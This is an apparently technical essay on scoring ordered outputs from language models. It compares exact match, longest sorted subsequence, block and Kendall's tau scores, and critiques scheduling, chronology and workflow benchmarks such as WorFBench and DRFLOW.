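On a list of 16, raising the per-item accuracy $q$ from 0.80 to 0.99 raises the exact-match score from 0.03 to 0.85. Someone who saw only that score might think the model had suddenly acquired an ability, although its accuracy on each item had improved by less than a quarter. Here $L$ is the length of the correct list. A sorted list always contains every activity, but the schedules for the largest instances are much shorter, because 16 activities of average length would take more than 17 hours and the generator's window is only 11 hours long.

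In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this formula to challenge the idea that larger models abruptly gain abilities that smaller ones lack. They tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on multiplication and addition. With longer answers, the share of exactly correct results rose sharply with model size. When they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that would have to change to make them correct, the improvement was smooth. In the benchmark collection BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed cases of sudden ability appeared under exact matching or a multiple-choice score that gives no partial credit.

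The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If we treat each sum as three independent digits, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of these figures, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. Exact accuracy rose by about 6 points per doubling in size between the two smaller models and by about 19 between the two larger ones, so progress seems to speed up. Digit accuracy rose by about 19 points per doubling and then by about 13, so by that measure progress slowed.

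The argument doesn't explain every jump. The same survey lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation, on which scores with partial credit also rose sharply. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that smoother scores can mislead too. It discusses the Brier score, the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the truth, where lower is better. For example, if each of four options is correct equally often, a model that is always certain of the same option scores 1.5 and one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions.

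The independence assumption is also false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a table of words and values and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. Nearly all the models got the first total right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had fewer than half of its runs entirely right by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. It fell further when the researchers put wrong totals in the earlier turns, so past errors made new ones more likely. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single response. According to *LEAD* (2026), long tasks with easy steps are still difficult for many models.

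In scheduling, a single error can change the rest of the list. Suppose a model misreads the times and takes activity 1 after activity 5. If it then follows the greedy rule correctly, it skips activity 2, takes activity 3, skips activity 4 and writes 5, 1, 3. The misreading makes two of the three positions wrong, but the number of activities is still 3.

Clustered errors like these make $q^L$ too low. If half of a model's responses are 5, 2, 4 and the other half are 5, 1, 3, positions are right two thirds of the time on average. The formula predicts an exact-match score of 0.30, but the true score is 0.50.

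The example also limits what we can conclude from the gap in Alam and Rastogi's results. A response such as 5, 1, 3 has the right number but the wrong list, even though the model made a real attempt with the proper method. Some of the gap must come from slips like this, and the scores don't show how much.

The rise in the scheduling vote from 0.004 to 0.34 may also overstate how abruptly the model improved. The vote on an instance changes from 0 to 1 when the correct list becomes more common than any wrong one. If the samples are spread over many different lists, a few more correct samples out of 256 may be enough. The rise in pass@256 from 0.14 to 0.64 doesn't depend on which list is most common, though a single extra correct response can still change an instance's score.

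### Correct schedules that exact match rejects

Some responses fail exact match although the schedule is fine. The list 4, 2, 5 would work as well as 5, 2, 4, but it gets the same score as a double-booked list. That is fair if the aim is to test whether the model follows instructions about order, but set match is the better score for testing whether it can schedule. Reporting both scores would show how many failures were only about order.

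Using only instances with a unique optimum keeps exact match from rejecting equally good schedules, but most practical planning problems aren't guaranteed to have one. Tso and colleagues compared the value of a plan with the best possible value, so any plan close enough to the optimum passes. *HeuriGym* (2025), a benchmark in which models write programs for large optimisation problems, accepts any solution that satisfies the constraints. For activity scheduling, a scoring program could accept any list of different, non-overlapping activities with as many entries as the best schedule. If the optimum is unique, this would give the same result as set match.

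## Exact sorting and the longest sorted subsequence: what each reveals

Unlike a schedule, a complete sorted list contains every activity, so only its order can be wrong. A program can mark that order as right or wrong, or give partial credit for the parts that are right. Several methods give partial credit, and their scores for the same list can differ sharply.

### Four scores from one list of positions

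Computing each of the four scores starts with replacing each ID with its place in the true order. In the five-activity example the true order is 5, 1, 2, 3, 4, so activity 5 becomes 1, activity 1 becomes 2, and so on. The list 5, 2, 1, 4, 3 becomes 1, 3, 2, 5, 4. A perfectly sorted list of $n$ activities becomes $1, 2, \dots, n$.

- **Exact sorting** is 1 if the positions run from 1 to $n$ in sequence, and otherwise 0.
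- **The longest sorted subsequence** is the largest number of positions that rise from left to right, with gaps allowed, as a share of $n$.
- **The longest sorted block** is the longest run of neighbours in which each position is exactly one more than the last, also as a share of $n$.
- **Kendall's tau** compares every pair of items. If $C$ pairs are in the right order and $D$ in the wrong order, then

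$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Tau is 1 for a correctly sorted list and −1 for a reversed one. The subsequence and block scores are at least $1/n$ for a list of $n$ items, because a single item always counts as sorted.

The list 5, 2, 1, 4, 3 has positions 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, so exact sorting scores 0. Positions 1, 3 and 5 are in increasing order, and no four positions are, so the longest sorted subsequence scores 3/5. No position is one more than the position before it, so the longest block is a single item and scores 1/5. Two of the ten pairs of positions are in the wrong order (3 before 2, and 5 before 4), which gives a tau of (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

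Now suppose a model copies the IDs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 from the table without sorting them. Their positions in the correct order are 2, 3, 4, 5, 1. The first four rise without a break, so the subsequence and block scores are both 4/5. Activity 5 should come first but comes last, so it is in the wrong order with all four others, and tau is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. The copied list scores higher than the first list on subsequence and block but lower on tau.

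The scores disagree because they count different operations. The number of items outside the longest sorted subsequence is the fewest that must be taken out and reinserted to sort the list. $D$ is the number of swaps between neighbours needed to sort it. In the copied table, only one item has to move, but it has to pass four others. In the first list, two items have to move, each by one place.

The longest sorted subsequence is the longest increasing subsequence of the positions, so the dynamic program from the second test problem can find it. All four scores require a single true order, which the tie-break by ID guarantees here. Tasks with several valid orders need a different kind of score.

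None of the four shows whether a list is good enough to produce the right schedule. The last column below gives what the greedy rule would pick if a model applied it faithfully to each list as written.

| Written list | Exact sorting | Longest subsequence | Longest block | Tau | Resulting schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 1.0 | 5, 2, 4 |
| 5, 2, 1, 4, 3 | 0 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 0.6 | 5, 2, 4 |
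| 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 0.2 | 5, 2, 4 |
| 1, 5, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0.8 | 1, 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0.2 | 1, 3 |

The second and third lists are badly sorted by most of these scores, yet they lead to the best schedule. The fourth has only one adjacent pair out of order, but it starts with activity 1, which rules out both 5 and 2. The position of activity 1 doesn't matter as long as 5 comes first, because the two overlap and the greedy rule then skips 1. Eight of the 120 possible orders lead to the correct schedule, and seven of those eight fail exact sorting.

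### What a random order scores

Partial credit is hard to interpret without knowing what a shuffled list would score. *A003316* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences gives the total length of the longest increasing subsequences over all orders of $n$ items. For five items, the total is 335 across 120 orders, so the longest increasing subsequence of a shuffled list averages about 2.79 items, or 56% of the list. The chance that a shuffled list is perfectly sorted is 1/120, or 0.8%.

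The table extends this to longer lists, up to the 16 activities in the largest instances. Its values for blocks and tau come from counting and standard formulas.

| Items | Chance of exact sorting | Average longest subsequence | Average longest block | Tau, average and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 120 | 56% | 34% | 0 ± 0.41 |
| 10 | 1 in 3.6 million | 43% | 17% | 0 ± 0.25 |
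| 16 | 1 in 21 trillion | 36% | 10% | 0 ± 0.19 |

Long blocks are rare in a shuffled list because each item has only one correct successor. A given item has about a $1/n$ chance of being directly followed by its successor, and there are $n-1$ places where this could happen. A random list therefore contains just under one such pair on average, whatever its length. Blocks of three or more are much less likely, appearing in only about one in 19 random lists of 16 items.

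Tau averages zero over random orders because reversing an order flips the sign of its score. For a list of $n$ items, tau's standard deviation is $\sqrt{2(2n+5)/(9n(n-1))}$, so large values become less likely by chance as the list grows.

The subsequence score stays high for longer because the items it counts need not be adjacent, which leaves many ways to pick items that are in order. A theorem by Erdős and Szekeres, discussed in Stanley (2005), *Increasing and Decreasing Subsequences of Permutations and Their Variants*, implies that any list of ten different items contains four in rising order or four in falling order.

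For very long lists the average longest increasing subsequence approaches $2\sqrt{n}$. *Asymptotics of the Longest Increasing Subsequence in Random Permutations* (2025) traces the question to Stanislaw Ulam in 1961 and credits the answer to two pairs of mathematicians in 1977, Logan and Shepp, and Vershik and Kerov. As a share of the list this is $2/\sqrt{n}$, which falls towards zero, but slowly. Stanley also gives the next term:

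$$E(n) \approx 2\sqrt{n} - 1.77\,n^{1/6}.$$

The correction matters for short lists. At 16 items, the first term alone gives 8, both terms together give about 5.2, and the true average is 5.8. Exact counts are better for lists as short as Alam and Rastogi's.

Given these levels, the worked example with a longest sorted subsequence of 3/5 is unremarkable, since 78 of the 120 possible orders do at least as well. The same list has a tau of 0.6, which only 14 of the 120 orders reach, so by that score it is clearly better than a typical shuffle. One way to correct for chance is to subtract the random average from the score and divide by 1 minus that average. On that scale, 3/5 becomes 0.09 and 4/5 becomes 0.55.

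The copied table scored 4/5 mostly by luck. The generator numbers activities in the order it draws them, and their times are random, so copying the table amounts to writing a random order. Only 17 of the 120 possible orders contain a sorted subsequence of four or more activities, and only three contain a block that long.

The score expected by chance also depends on the length of the list, so an average over lists of different lengths is hard to interpret. A subsequence score of 0.45 is below the average for random orderings of five items but well above the average for 16.

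### Sorted lists before and after training

Alam and Rastogi scored the sorted lists in the responses of four models on activity scheduling.

| Model | Exact sorting | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.17% | 0.248 |
| Trained on the number | 0.43% | 0.290 |
| Trained on the exact sequence | 2.01% | 0.517 |
| Trained on the sequence, with credit for a correct beginning | 1.85% | 0.444 |

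Both sequence rewards raised both sorting scores, although neither reward depended on the sorted list. But even the best model almost never sorted the list perfectly. The same models produced much better schedules, so Alam and Rastogi conclude that the sorting step does not reliably drive the final choice, and they describe the sorted list as a superficial preface.

The main text describes the partial score as the longest correctly sorted subsequence, but the formula in the appendix requires an unbroken run. The confusion may come from the abbreviation LCS, which can stand for either "longest common subsequence" or "longest common substring", and a substring has no gaps. For the list 5, 2, 1, 4, 3, the two definitions give scores of 3/5 and 1/5, respectively.

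The reported values fit the block definition better. As a subsequence score, 0.248 would be below the random average at every list length in the study, which would be strange for a model asked to sort, though incomplete lists could also lower the score. As a block score, 0.248 is within the range that random orders produce, from 0.34 at five items to 0.10 at 16. The untrained model's lists may therefore be little better than shuffled, and the same could be true of the model trained on the number.

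### Which lists entered each score

The scoring program collected up to four candidate lists from each response:

- a complete list in a paragraph that mentions sorting;
- the IDs in the line that gives the final schedule;
- IDs in the order in which the response first mentions them, in the form "ID 5";
- the longest run of whole numbers with commas between them.

Only the first kind could count for exact sorting, and only if it contained every ID once. For the partial score, the program used the candidate with the longest sorted block.

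Taking the best of several lists raises the score even if none of them involved any sorting. For random lists of five items, the average longest block is 34% of the list. The better of two independent random lists averages 42%, and the best of four averages 50%. Candidates from the same response usually overlap, so the real effect is probably smaller, but it still raises scores for responses that mention IDs in several places.

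The final schedule is a more serious problem, because a correct schedule is already in order of finish time. Suppose the activities with true positions 1, 2, 3 and 5 make up the best schedule. A response that gives only those four scores 3/5 for its sorted block without writing a sorted list. The effect is smaller when the schedule skips more activities. For example, the schedule 5, 2, 4 from the running example scores only 1/5. The sequence rewards made correct schedules much more common, so some of the rise from 0.290 to 0.517 may come from better schedules. Alam and Rastogi don't report how often the winning candidate was the schedule line.

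When the program found no list in a response, it counted the response as wrong for exact sorting but left it out of the average for the partial score. It found a list in over 84% of the trained models' responses and in 40% of the untrained model's. These rates probably refer to complete sorted lists, because the appendix uses "extraction success" in that sense.

Dividing the exact sorting scores by these rates gives the share of the lists the program found that were correct. This share is about 0.4% for the untrained model and between 0.4% and 0.5% for the model trained on the number, so most of the difference between their exact sorting scores comes from the second model writing more lists that the program could read. The share is between 2.0% and 2.4% for the model trained on exact sequences, so its improvement remains.

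Leaving out missing lists may have made the improvement in the partial score look smaller. If the 40% and 84% coverage rates also applied to this score, counting every missing list as zero would give about 0.10 before training and 0.43 after training on exact sequences. But the partial score accepts more kinds of list, so its actual coverage was probably higher.

The program could also miss correct lists because it stopped reading a paragraph at words such as "so", "next" and "choose". If a response said it had sorted the activities by end time, "so the order is 5, 1, 2, 3, 4", the program would find no sorted list. A sorted table without the word "ID" in each row could fail too. The exact-sorting rates are therefore lower limits, but the extraction rate for trained models was high, so most of their failures were probably real sorting errors.

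### Comparing one response with the best of 256

Alam and Rastogi compare exact sorting of about 2% with a pass@256 of about 0.60 for correct schedules. The first figure appears to be an average over individual responses, while pass@256 counts an instance as solved if any of its 256 responses is correct. If each response had a 2% chance of a perfect sort on every instance, 256 responses would include at least one perfect sort on over 99% of instances. In practice, correct sorts would cluster on easy instances, so pass@256 for sorting would be lower, but it could still be far above 2%.

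The value of 0.60 is also doubtful. For the same two models, the paper reports majority-vote sequence scores of 0.72 and 0.71. A majority vote can't be correct unless at least one response contains the right schedule, so pass@256 can't be lower than the majority-vote score on the same samples.

The majority vote allows a fairer comparison. If a correct schedule required a perfectly sorted list, only about five of every 256 responses could have a correct schedule, apart from responses whose lists the program missed. It would then be very hard for the correct schedule to win the vote on 72% of instances, so many correct schedules almost certainly came with a wrongly sorted list.

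This supports the claim that a model can find the right schedule without first writing a correct sort, but it doesn't show that the written list had no effect on the answer. A model could apply the greedy rule correctly to a list with some errors, such as 5, 2, 1, 4, 3, and still get the best schedule. Exact sorting scores that list zero, the same as a random list.

One could also run the greedy rule on each list the model wrote and compare the result with the model's schedule. If the rule turned a wrong list into the same wrong schedule the model gave, that would be evidence that the model used the list. Frequent mismatches would support Alam and Rastogi. Showing that the written steps cause the answer would still require changing them and seeing whether the answer changes.

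### Sorting historical events

A model can get a low exact-match score even when its lists are mostly in order, especially if the lists are long. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, measured both exact match and tau on lists of historical events. They were interested in financial forecasting, where researchers sometimes tell a model to ignore everything after a certain date and need to know whether it can.

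They first asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without a separate reasoning stage, for the year of each event and dropped the events it got wrong. This left 100 events, one for each year of the twentieth century. They then gave the model shuffled lists of these events to put in order, with 20 trials at each list length. Since GPT-4.1 had already dated every event correctly, its ordering errors were unlikely to come from not knowing the dates.

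The share of pairs in the wrong order is $(1-\tau)/2$, so the reported tau also gives the average number of wrong pairs per list.

| Events | Exact match | Tau | Wrong pairs per list | Total pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 2.7 | 45 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.87 | 12 | 190 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.81 | 116 | 1,225 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.66 | about 840 | 4,950 |

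GPT-4.1 ordered about 94% of pairs correctly at every list length from five to 20 events. Exact match fell from 0.45 to 0 over the same range, mainly because longer lists have more pairs that can be wrong (10 pairs at five events, 190 at 20). If wrong pairs occurred independently, with an average of $m$ per list, the chance of a list with none would be about $e^{-m}$. That gives 0.55 at five events, 0.07 at ten and practically zero at 20. These values are close to the observed scores, even though wrong pairs aren't fully independent, since one misplaced event can create several.

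Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman conclude that performance degrades quickly as the problem becomes more complex. That is true when the whole timeline must be correct. Their results also show that the model's ability to tell which of two events came first declines little with fewer than 50 events, but clearly at 100.

They also compared the model with 1,000 random orders at each length. GPT-4.1's average tau was higher than 98% of the random orders at five events, and higher than all of them from ten upwards. At 20 events or more, the model and the random orders both scored zero on exact match, so that measure could not distinguish them. In another test they used events that were mostly 50 to 200 years apart, which should be easier to order. Exact match rose only slightly, to 0.55 at five events and 0.20 at ten, and was still zero from 15 upwards, while tau stayed around 0.9.

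Models that reasoned before answering did much better on a related task, putting US presidents in order. With medium or high reasoning effort, GPT-5 ordered every list perfectly, up to the full set of 43 names. With minimal effort, it got only 15% of the 20-name lists exactly right, although its tau was 0.92. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman also write that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was perfect at every length with extended thinking on. But a table in their appendix shows its exact match falling from 1.00 at five names to 0.55 at 43, so it is unclear which is right.

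### When items are missing or extra

In the presidents task, GPT-4.1 sometimes left out names or added others. To keep these errors from distorting the order scores, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman removed the affected names and calculated tau on the rest. They warn that a high score then shows only that the remaining names are well ordered.

The effect is clearest on the longest list, which contained all 43 presidents in the study. GPT-4.1's average tau on this list was 1.000, but its exact match was 0 because 95% of its responses contained extra names. The study had left out Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump, who each served two nonconsecutive terms, so the extra names were probably theirs. GPT-4.1 seems to have recited the familiar list of presidents instead of sorting the one in the prompt.

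The cleaning step may also have removed the wrong names. It treated any name ranked beyond the length of the prompt's list as an addition. If a model inserted Cleveland in his proper place, everyone after him would move down, and the last president would be treated as the addition instead. That would explain why Barack Obama and Joe Biden were the two most frequent "extra" names, even though both were always in the 43-name prompt and usually in the 40-name one.

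The problem is worse when the model has to select the names first. In one test, GPT-4.1 received the 43 presidents in random order and had to pick out those born in Ohio or Virginia, then put them in order. It found the right set of 15 in none of 100 trials. When it had to pick presidents whose first names start with A, B or C instead, it found the right set in two. It often checked surnames rather than first names, and so wrongly included Biden and Martin Van Buren.

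Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman scored order only in trials where the model returned exactly the right set. GPT-4.1 did so in two trials under one condition and none under the other, so even a perfect tau would have described only 2% of its responses. They report the filtering rates separately, which prevents a misleading result, but anyone who quoted only the order score would miss the main failure, which was returning the wrong set. When the model received the 15 names directly, it ordered them correctly 44% of the time. Another 41% of its responses had only ordering errors, and the remaining 15% had the wrong number of names.

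Reasoning removed most of the filtering errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the right presidents from Ohio and Virginia in 2 of 100 trials without extended thinking and in 98 with it. GPT-5 at medium effort found the right set every time under both conditions.

*SortBench* (2025), a benchmark for sorting lists, handles missing and extra items by scoring order and faithfulness to the input separately. It averages the two scores and multiplies the result by a validity score, which lowers the total if a program can't read the list. The separate scores are useful, but the total doesn't show which one was low. A list with perfect faithfulness and an order score of 0.5 averages 0.75, as does a perfectly ordered list with a faithfulness score of 0.5.

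### Matching the scores to the fault

Together, the scores can narrow down what went wrong. The table below shows lists of ten items, with each item written as its position in the correct order. All of the lists fail exact sorting.

| Written order | Longest subsequence | Longest block | Tau | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7, 10, 9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.78 | small slips between neighbours |
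| 2 to 10, then 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 | one item overlooked and added at the end |
| 6 to 10, then 1 to 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.11 | two sorted parts in the wrong order |
| 10 down to 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1 | sorting in the wrong direction |
| 1 to 5 only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 on the items listed | stopping early |
| random order, on average | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0 | no effective sorting |

Three of these lists have a longest sorted subsequence of 0.5, which is only a little above chance for ten items. Tau and the block score are needed to tell them apart. A high tau with short blocks suggests that the model got the overall order right but confused items that are close together, which fits GPT-4.1's results on historical events. Long blocks with a low tau suggest that the model sorted parts of the list correctly but combined them badly, or moved one item a long way.

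The reversed list gets the lowest possible partial scores, although the model that wrote it must have compared the items correctly. A strongly negative tau therefore suggests that the model misunderstood the instruction. The list that stops after five items has a perfect tau, and only a check for missing items would catch the error. A stricter version of tau could count every pair with a missing item as wrong. Only 10 of the 45 pairs would then be right, and the score would fall from 1 to −0.56.

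A copied table can produce almost any of these patterns, depending on the order of its rows, so a program can detect copying only by also comparing the written list with the table.

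## Partial-order fidelity when more than one order is correct

Sorting activities by finish time has one correct result, but the steps of a plan can often go in several correct orders. Suppose someone is organising a dinner in four steps: book a table (A), collect the guests' addresses (B), send the invitations (C) and count the replies (D). A and B can come in either order, but both must come before C, because the invitations need a venue and an address. C must come before D.

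Requirements like these form a partial order, which fixes the order of some pairs of steps and leaves the rest free. A dependency graph shows each requirement as an arrow from a step to one that must come after it. The dinner has three arrows, A→C, B→C and C→D, so A and B must also come before D. A valid ordering, or topological order, is a list of all the steps in which every arrow points forwards. Of the 24 possible orders, only A, B, C, D and B, A, C, D are valid.

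Partial-order fidelity is how well a listed order respects the required before-and-after relations, with credit for partial success. Longest sorted subsequence and Kendall's tau can't measure it directly, because they compare a list with a single reference. The table uses A, B, C, D as the reference for those two scores, and its last two columns each show a possible fix.

| Response | Valid | Longest sorted subsequence | Tau | Required precedences satisfied | Best subsequence over valid orderings |
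|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D | yes | 3/4 | 0.67 | 3/3 | 4/4 |
| A, B, D, C | no | 3/4 | 0.67 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| D, A, B, C | no | 3/4 | 0 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The first two responses each swap one pair of adjacent steps, so they get the same reference-based scores. The order is still correct when A and B are swapped, but swapping C and D means counting the replies before anyone has an invitation.

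### Two ways to allow for free steps

The first repair ignores the reference list and checks the arrows:

$$\text{precedence satisfaction} = \frac{\text{arrows } u \to v \text{ with } u \text{ listed before } v}{\text{all arrows}}.$$

This score depends on which arrows the graph contains. The lists A, B, D, C and D, A, B, C both break only the arrow C→D, so they both score 2/3, even though the second puts D before everything it depends on. If implied requirements also count, the scores are 4/5 and 2/5. So two people who draw the same plan, one with the arrow A→D and one without it, could give the same response different scores.

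The second repair still uses the longest sorted subsequence but computes it against every valid ordering and takes the best score. B, A, C, D matches one of the two valid orderings exactly and scores 4/4. A, B, D, C has three steps in order relative to the reference and two relative to the other valid ordering, so it scores 3/4.

The two repairs also have different chance levels. A random order satisfies half of the arrows on average, whatever the graph. The average score for the best subsequence rises as more steps can go in any order. It is 60% for four steps with one correct order, 67% for the dinner plan, and 100% for a plan with no ordering requirements.

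In the scheduling example, precedence satisfaction also separates the sorted lists that exact sorting could not. The greedy rule produces the best schedule from exactly eight orders, those with 5 before 1 and 2, and 2 before 3 and 4. The badly sorted list 5, 2, 1, 4, 3 satisfies all four requirements, while 1, 5, 2, 3, 4, which leads to the wrong schedule, satisfies three. These requirements are specific to that instance, so a program would have to work them out again for each set of activities.

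### The WorFBench chain score

*Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (Qiao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) applies the second repair to plans that language models write. Its benchmark, WorFBench, gives a model a task and a list of available actions, and the model has to write the steps in order and then the arrows between them. GPT-4 generated most of the reference workflows from existing datasets, and human volunteers checked the test set.

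Models word their steps freely, so the scoring program first matches predicted steps to reference steps by meaning. It turns every step into a vector with Sentence-BERT, a network that gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. Two steps can match only if the cosine similarity of their vectors is at least 0.6, and the program picks the best one-to-one matching overall.

It then compares the matched steps with the valid orderings and finds the best subsequence, of length $l$. If the model wrote $P$ steps and the reference has $R$, then

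$$\text{precision} = \frac{l}{P}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{l}{R}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2l}{P+R}.$$

Precision falls when the model adds steps, and recall falls when it leaves steps out. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. For the dinner, the response B, A, C has a precision of 1, a recall of 3/4 and an F1 of 0.86. A response with all four steps in a valid order plus four irrelevant ones has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

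The chain score uses only the list of steps. A separate graph score is based on the largest set of matched steps that have the same arrows between them in both graphs. One example task consists of three unrelated requests: analyse a log file, look up a network policy and fetch some publicity figures. OpenAI's o1 listed all three, which earns full marks on the chain score in any order. But its graph made the second and third requests depend on the first. Excluding the start and end markers, the largest matching set contains two of the three steps, so the graph score is 2/3.

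On average, GPT-4 scored 67.3% on chains and 52.5% on graphs. When Qiao and colleagues gave it the reference steps in a correct order and asked only for the arrows, its graph score rose to 74.6%. So a model may have the right steps in a correct order and still get wrong which steps depend on which. These results are for 2024 models, and newer ones may do better.

### Too many valid orderings

The number of valid orderings can grow quickly. Three independent steps have six orderings and ten have 3,628,800. Two chains of ten steps with no arrows between them can interleave in 184,756 ways. Qiao and colleagues therefore stop at 20 orderings per workflow. In their test set, 86% of the workflows have at most five orderings and 96% have at most 20. In the other 4%, a valid response might lose marks because it matches none of the orderings the program tried.

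We can compute the same score without listing any orderings. A set of steps can keep its listed order in some valid ordering if and only if no two of them break a direct or implied requirement. The best subsequence is therefore the largest set of listed steps with no such pair. Because the broken requirements form a partial order, a standard matching algorithm can find this set quickly even for large graphs.

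*WORKFLOWPERTURB* (Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version of the chain score, which compares each response only with the order in which the reference workflow lists its steps. This is exact if every step has to wait for the one before it, since only one order is then valid. The paper reports that such linear workflows dominate its data.

For workflows with free steps, the score is right only if the response agrees closely enough with the reference. It can be too low but never too high, because the reference is one of the valid orderings. On the dinner plan, B, A, C, D and A, B, D, C both score 0.75. The error can be much larger, since a fully valid response that lists the three unrelated requests in reverse would score 1/3.

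### How the scores respond to damaged workflows

Kanda and colleagues wanted to know what a given drop in one of these scores means because they ran a system that turns troubleshooting guides into workflows. Each time the system's model or prompts changed, engineers had to decide whether the new workflow was still as good as the approved one.

They took 4,973 workflows with at least five steps from WorFBench's training data and made nine damaged versions of each by removing, merging or rewording about 10%, 30% or 50% of the steps, which gave 44,757 variants. Language models made the changes, and a program checked how many steps had changed. A manual check of 90 variants found one that didn't follow the instructions.

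The table gives the average scores at 10%, 30% and 50% damage. BLEU and GLEU measure shared words and phrases, and BERTScore compares meanings using a language model's representations. The judge, GPT-4o, graded each variant against the original from 0 to 5, and Kanda and colleagues rescaled those grades to a 0–1 scale.

| Score | Steps removed | Steps merged | Steps reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain F1 | 0.90, 0.76, 0.61 | 0.86, 0.66, 0.44 | 0.96, 0.91, 0.85 |
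| Graph F1 | 0.90, 0.76, 0.61 | 0.86, 0.66, 0.45 | 0.97, 0.91, 0.85 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.81, 0.61, 0.44 | 0.74, 0.46, 0.17 | 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 |
| BLEU | 0.79, 0.52, 0.29 | 0.87, 0.71, 0.51 | 0.85, 0.66, 0.50 |
| GLEU | 0.80, 0.58, 0.42 | 0.86, 0.70, 0.53 | 0.86, 0.67, 0.52 |
| BERTScore | 0.81, 0.68, 0.72 | 0.41, 0.36, 0.32 | 0.94, 0.86, 0.79 |
| Judge | 0.64, 0.36, 0.32 | 0.65, 0.41, 0.37 | 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 |

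When steps are missing, chain F1 mostly reflects how many are missing. The median workflow has six steps, and the number of steps to remove was rounded up, so the three levels removed one, two and three steps. If the remaining steps all match and stay in order, F1 is 10/11, 8/10 and 6/9, or 0.91, 0.80 and 0.67. For a five-step workflow, it is 0.89, 0.75 and 0.57. The observed averages are close to these values.

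Kanda and colleagues define tau over the steps that match, so it should stay at 1 when a step is removed, because the order of the others doesn't change. Instead it fell to 0.44. The values are close to the share of steps that remain, which for a six-step workflow is 0.83, 0.67 and 0.50 after one, two and three removals. Their program therefore probably penalises a difference in length, which the formula doesn't include. Merging neighbouring steps doesn't reverse their order either, yet tau fell even further. Kanda and colleagues describe tau as a specific test of ordering and recommend it as the main warning sign for merged steps. Tau did respond strongly to merging, but that is weak evidence that it was detecting wrong order.

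BERTScore rose when the share of steps removed went from 30% to 50%. The program compares steps by position until the shorter list ends. A missing step shifts every step after it, but a much shorter list leaves fewer shifted steps to compare. The judge's grades fell sharply at first and then barely moved, so they don't distinguish well between 30% and 50% removal.

Rewording changed no step and no arrow, so the structural scores should have stayed at 1. But at the three levels, graph F1 fell below 1 for 20%, 42% and 59% of the variants, and the lowest score was 0.27. This was mostly because of how steps were matched. Kanda and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, stricter than the 0.6 in WorFBench, and some reworded steps fell below it. A step that fails to match lowers both precision and recall, as if the model had left it out and added an irrelevant one. With one failed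 match in a six-step workflow, chain F1 drops to 0.83, which is lower than if the step had been missing. Kanda and colleagues didn't test other thresholds. A lower one would recognise more rewordings but might also match steps that mean different things.

This makes it hard to use a single cut-off. An alarm set to flag structural scores below 0.75 missed 42% of the workflows with 30% of their steps removed. It also flagged about a fifth of the workflows whose only change was new wording in half the steps.

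The experiment didn't include reordering, the fault that matters most for an order score. Kanda and colleagues list this omission as a limitation, along with the absence of added steps and wrong dependencies. The remaining steps kept their order in the variants, so comparing them with a single reference ordering did no harm here, but we can't tell from the results how much harm it would do elsewhere. A useful extension would test two kinds of swap in each workflow, one between independent steps and one between a step and another that depends on it. A good order score should stay at 1 after the first swap and fall after the second.

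### Why order needs a completeness score beside it

As with the lists of presidents, a model that has to find the items itself can get a high order score while missing some of them. *DRFLOW* (Khondaker, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that shows the same effect for workflows. Each task asks how to do something at a fictional organisation, such as obtaining a patient's consent through an interpreter. The model has to piece the procedure together from company documents and use the user's emails and chats to decide which branches apply. The "mixed" version of each task adds documents about similar cases.

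The order score, called topology, measures pairwise concordance, meaning whether pairs of predicted steps that match reference steps come in the same order as in the reference. The averages below cover four models. The basic agent reads all the documents and writes the workflow directly, and the planning agent searches in stages.

| Agent and tasks | Pairwise order | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
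| Basic, original tasks | 52.7% | 21.3% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| Planning, original tasks | 90.8% | 69.3% | 52.3% | 57.9% |
| Planning, mixed tasks | 86.8% | 58.7% | 38.0% | 43.9% |

The extra documents lowered the planning agent's F1 by 14 points but its order score by only four. With Claude Opus 4.5, the basic agent scored 70.1% on order but found only 27.9% of the reference steps. The reference workflows average about 12 steps, so it found three or four in a typical task. These form only three to six pairs, compared with 66 for a full list of 12. Newer models show the same pattern. On a subset of 15 tasks, the planning agent with Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91.2% on order and 69.1% on F1.

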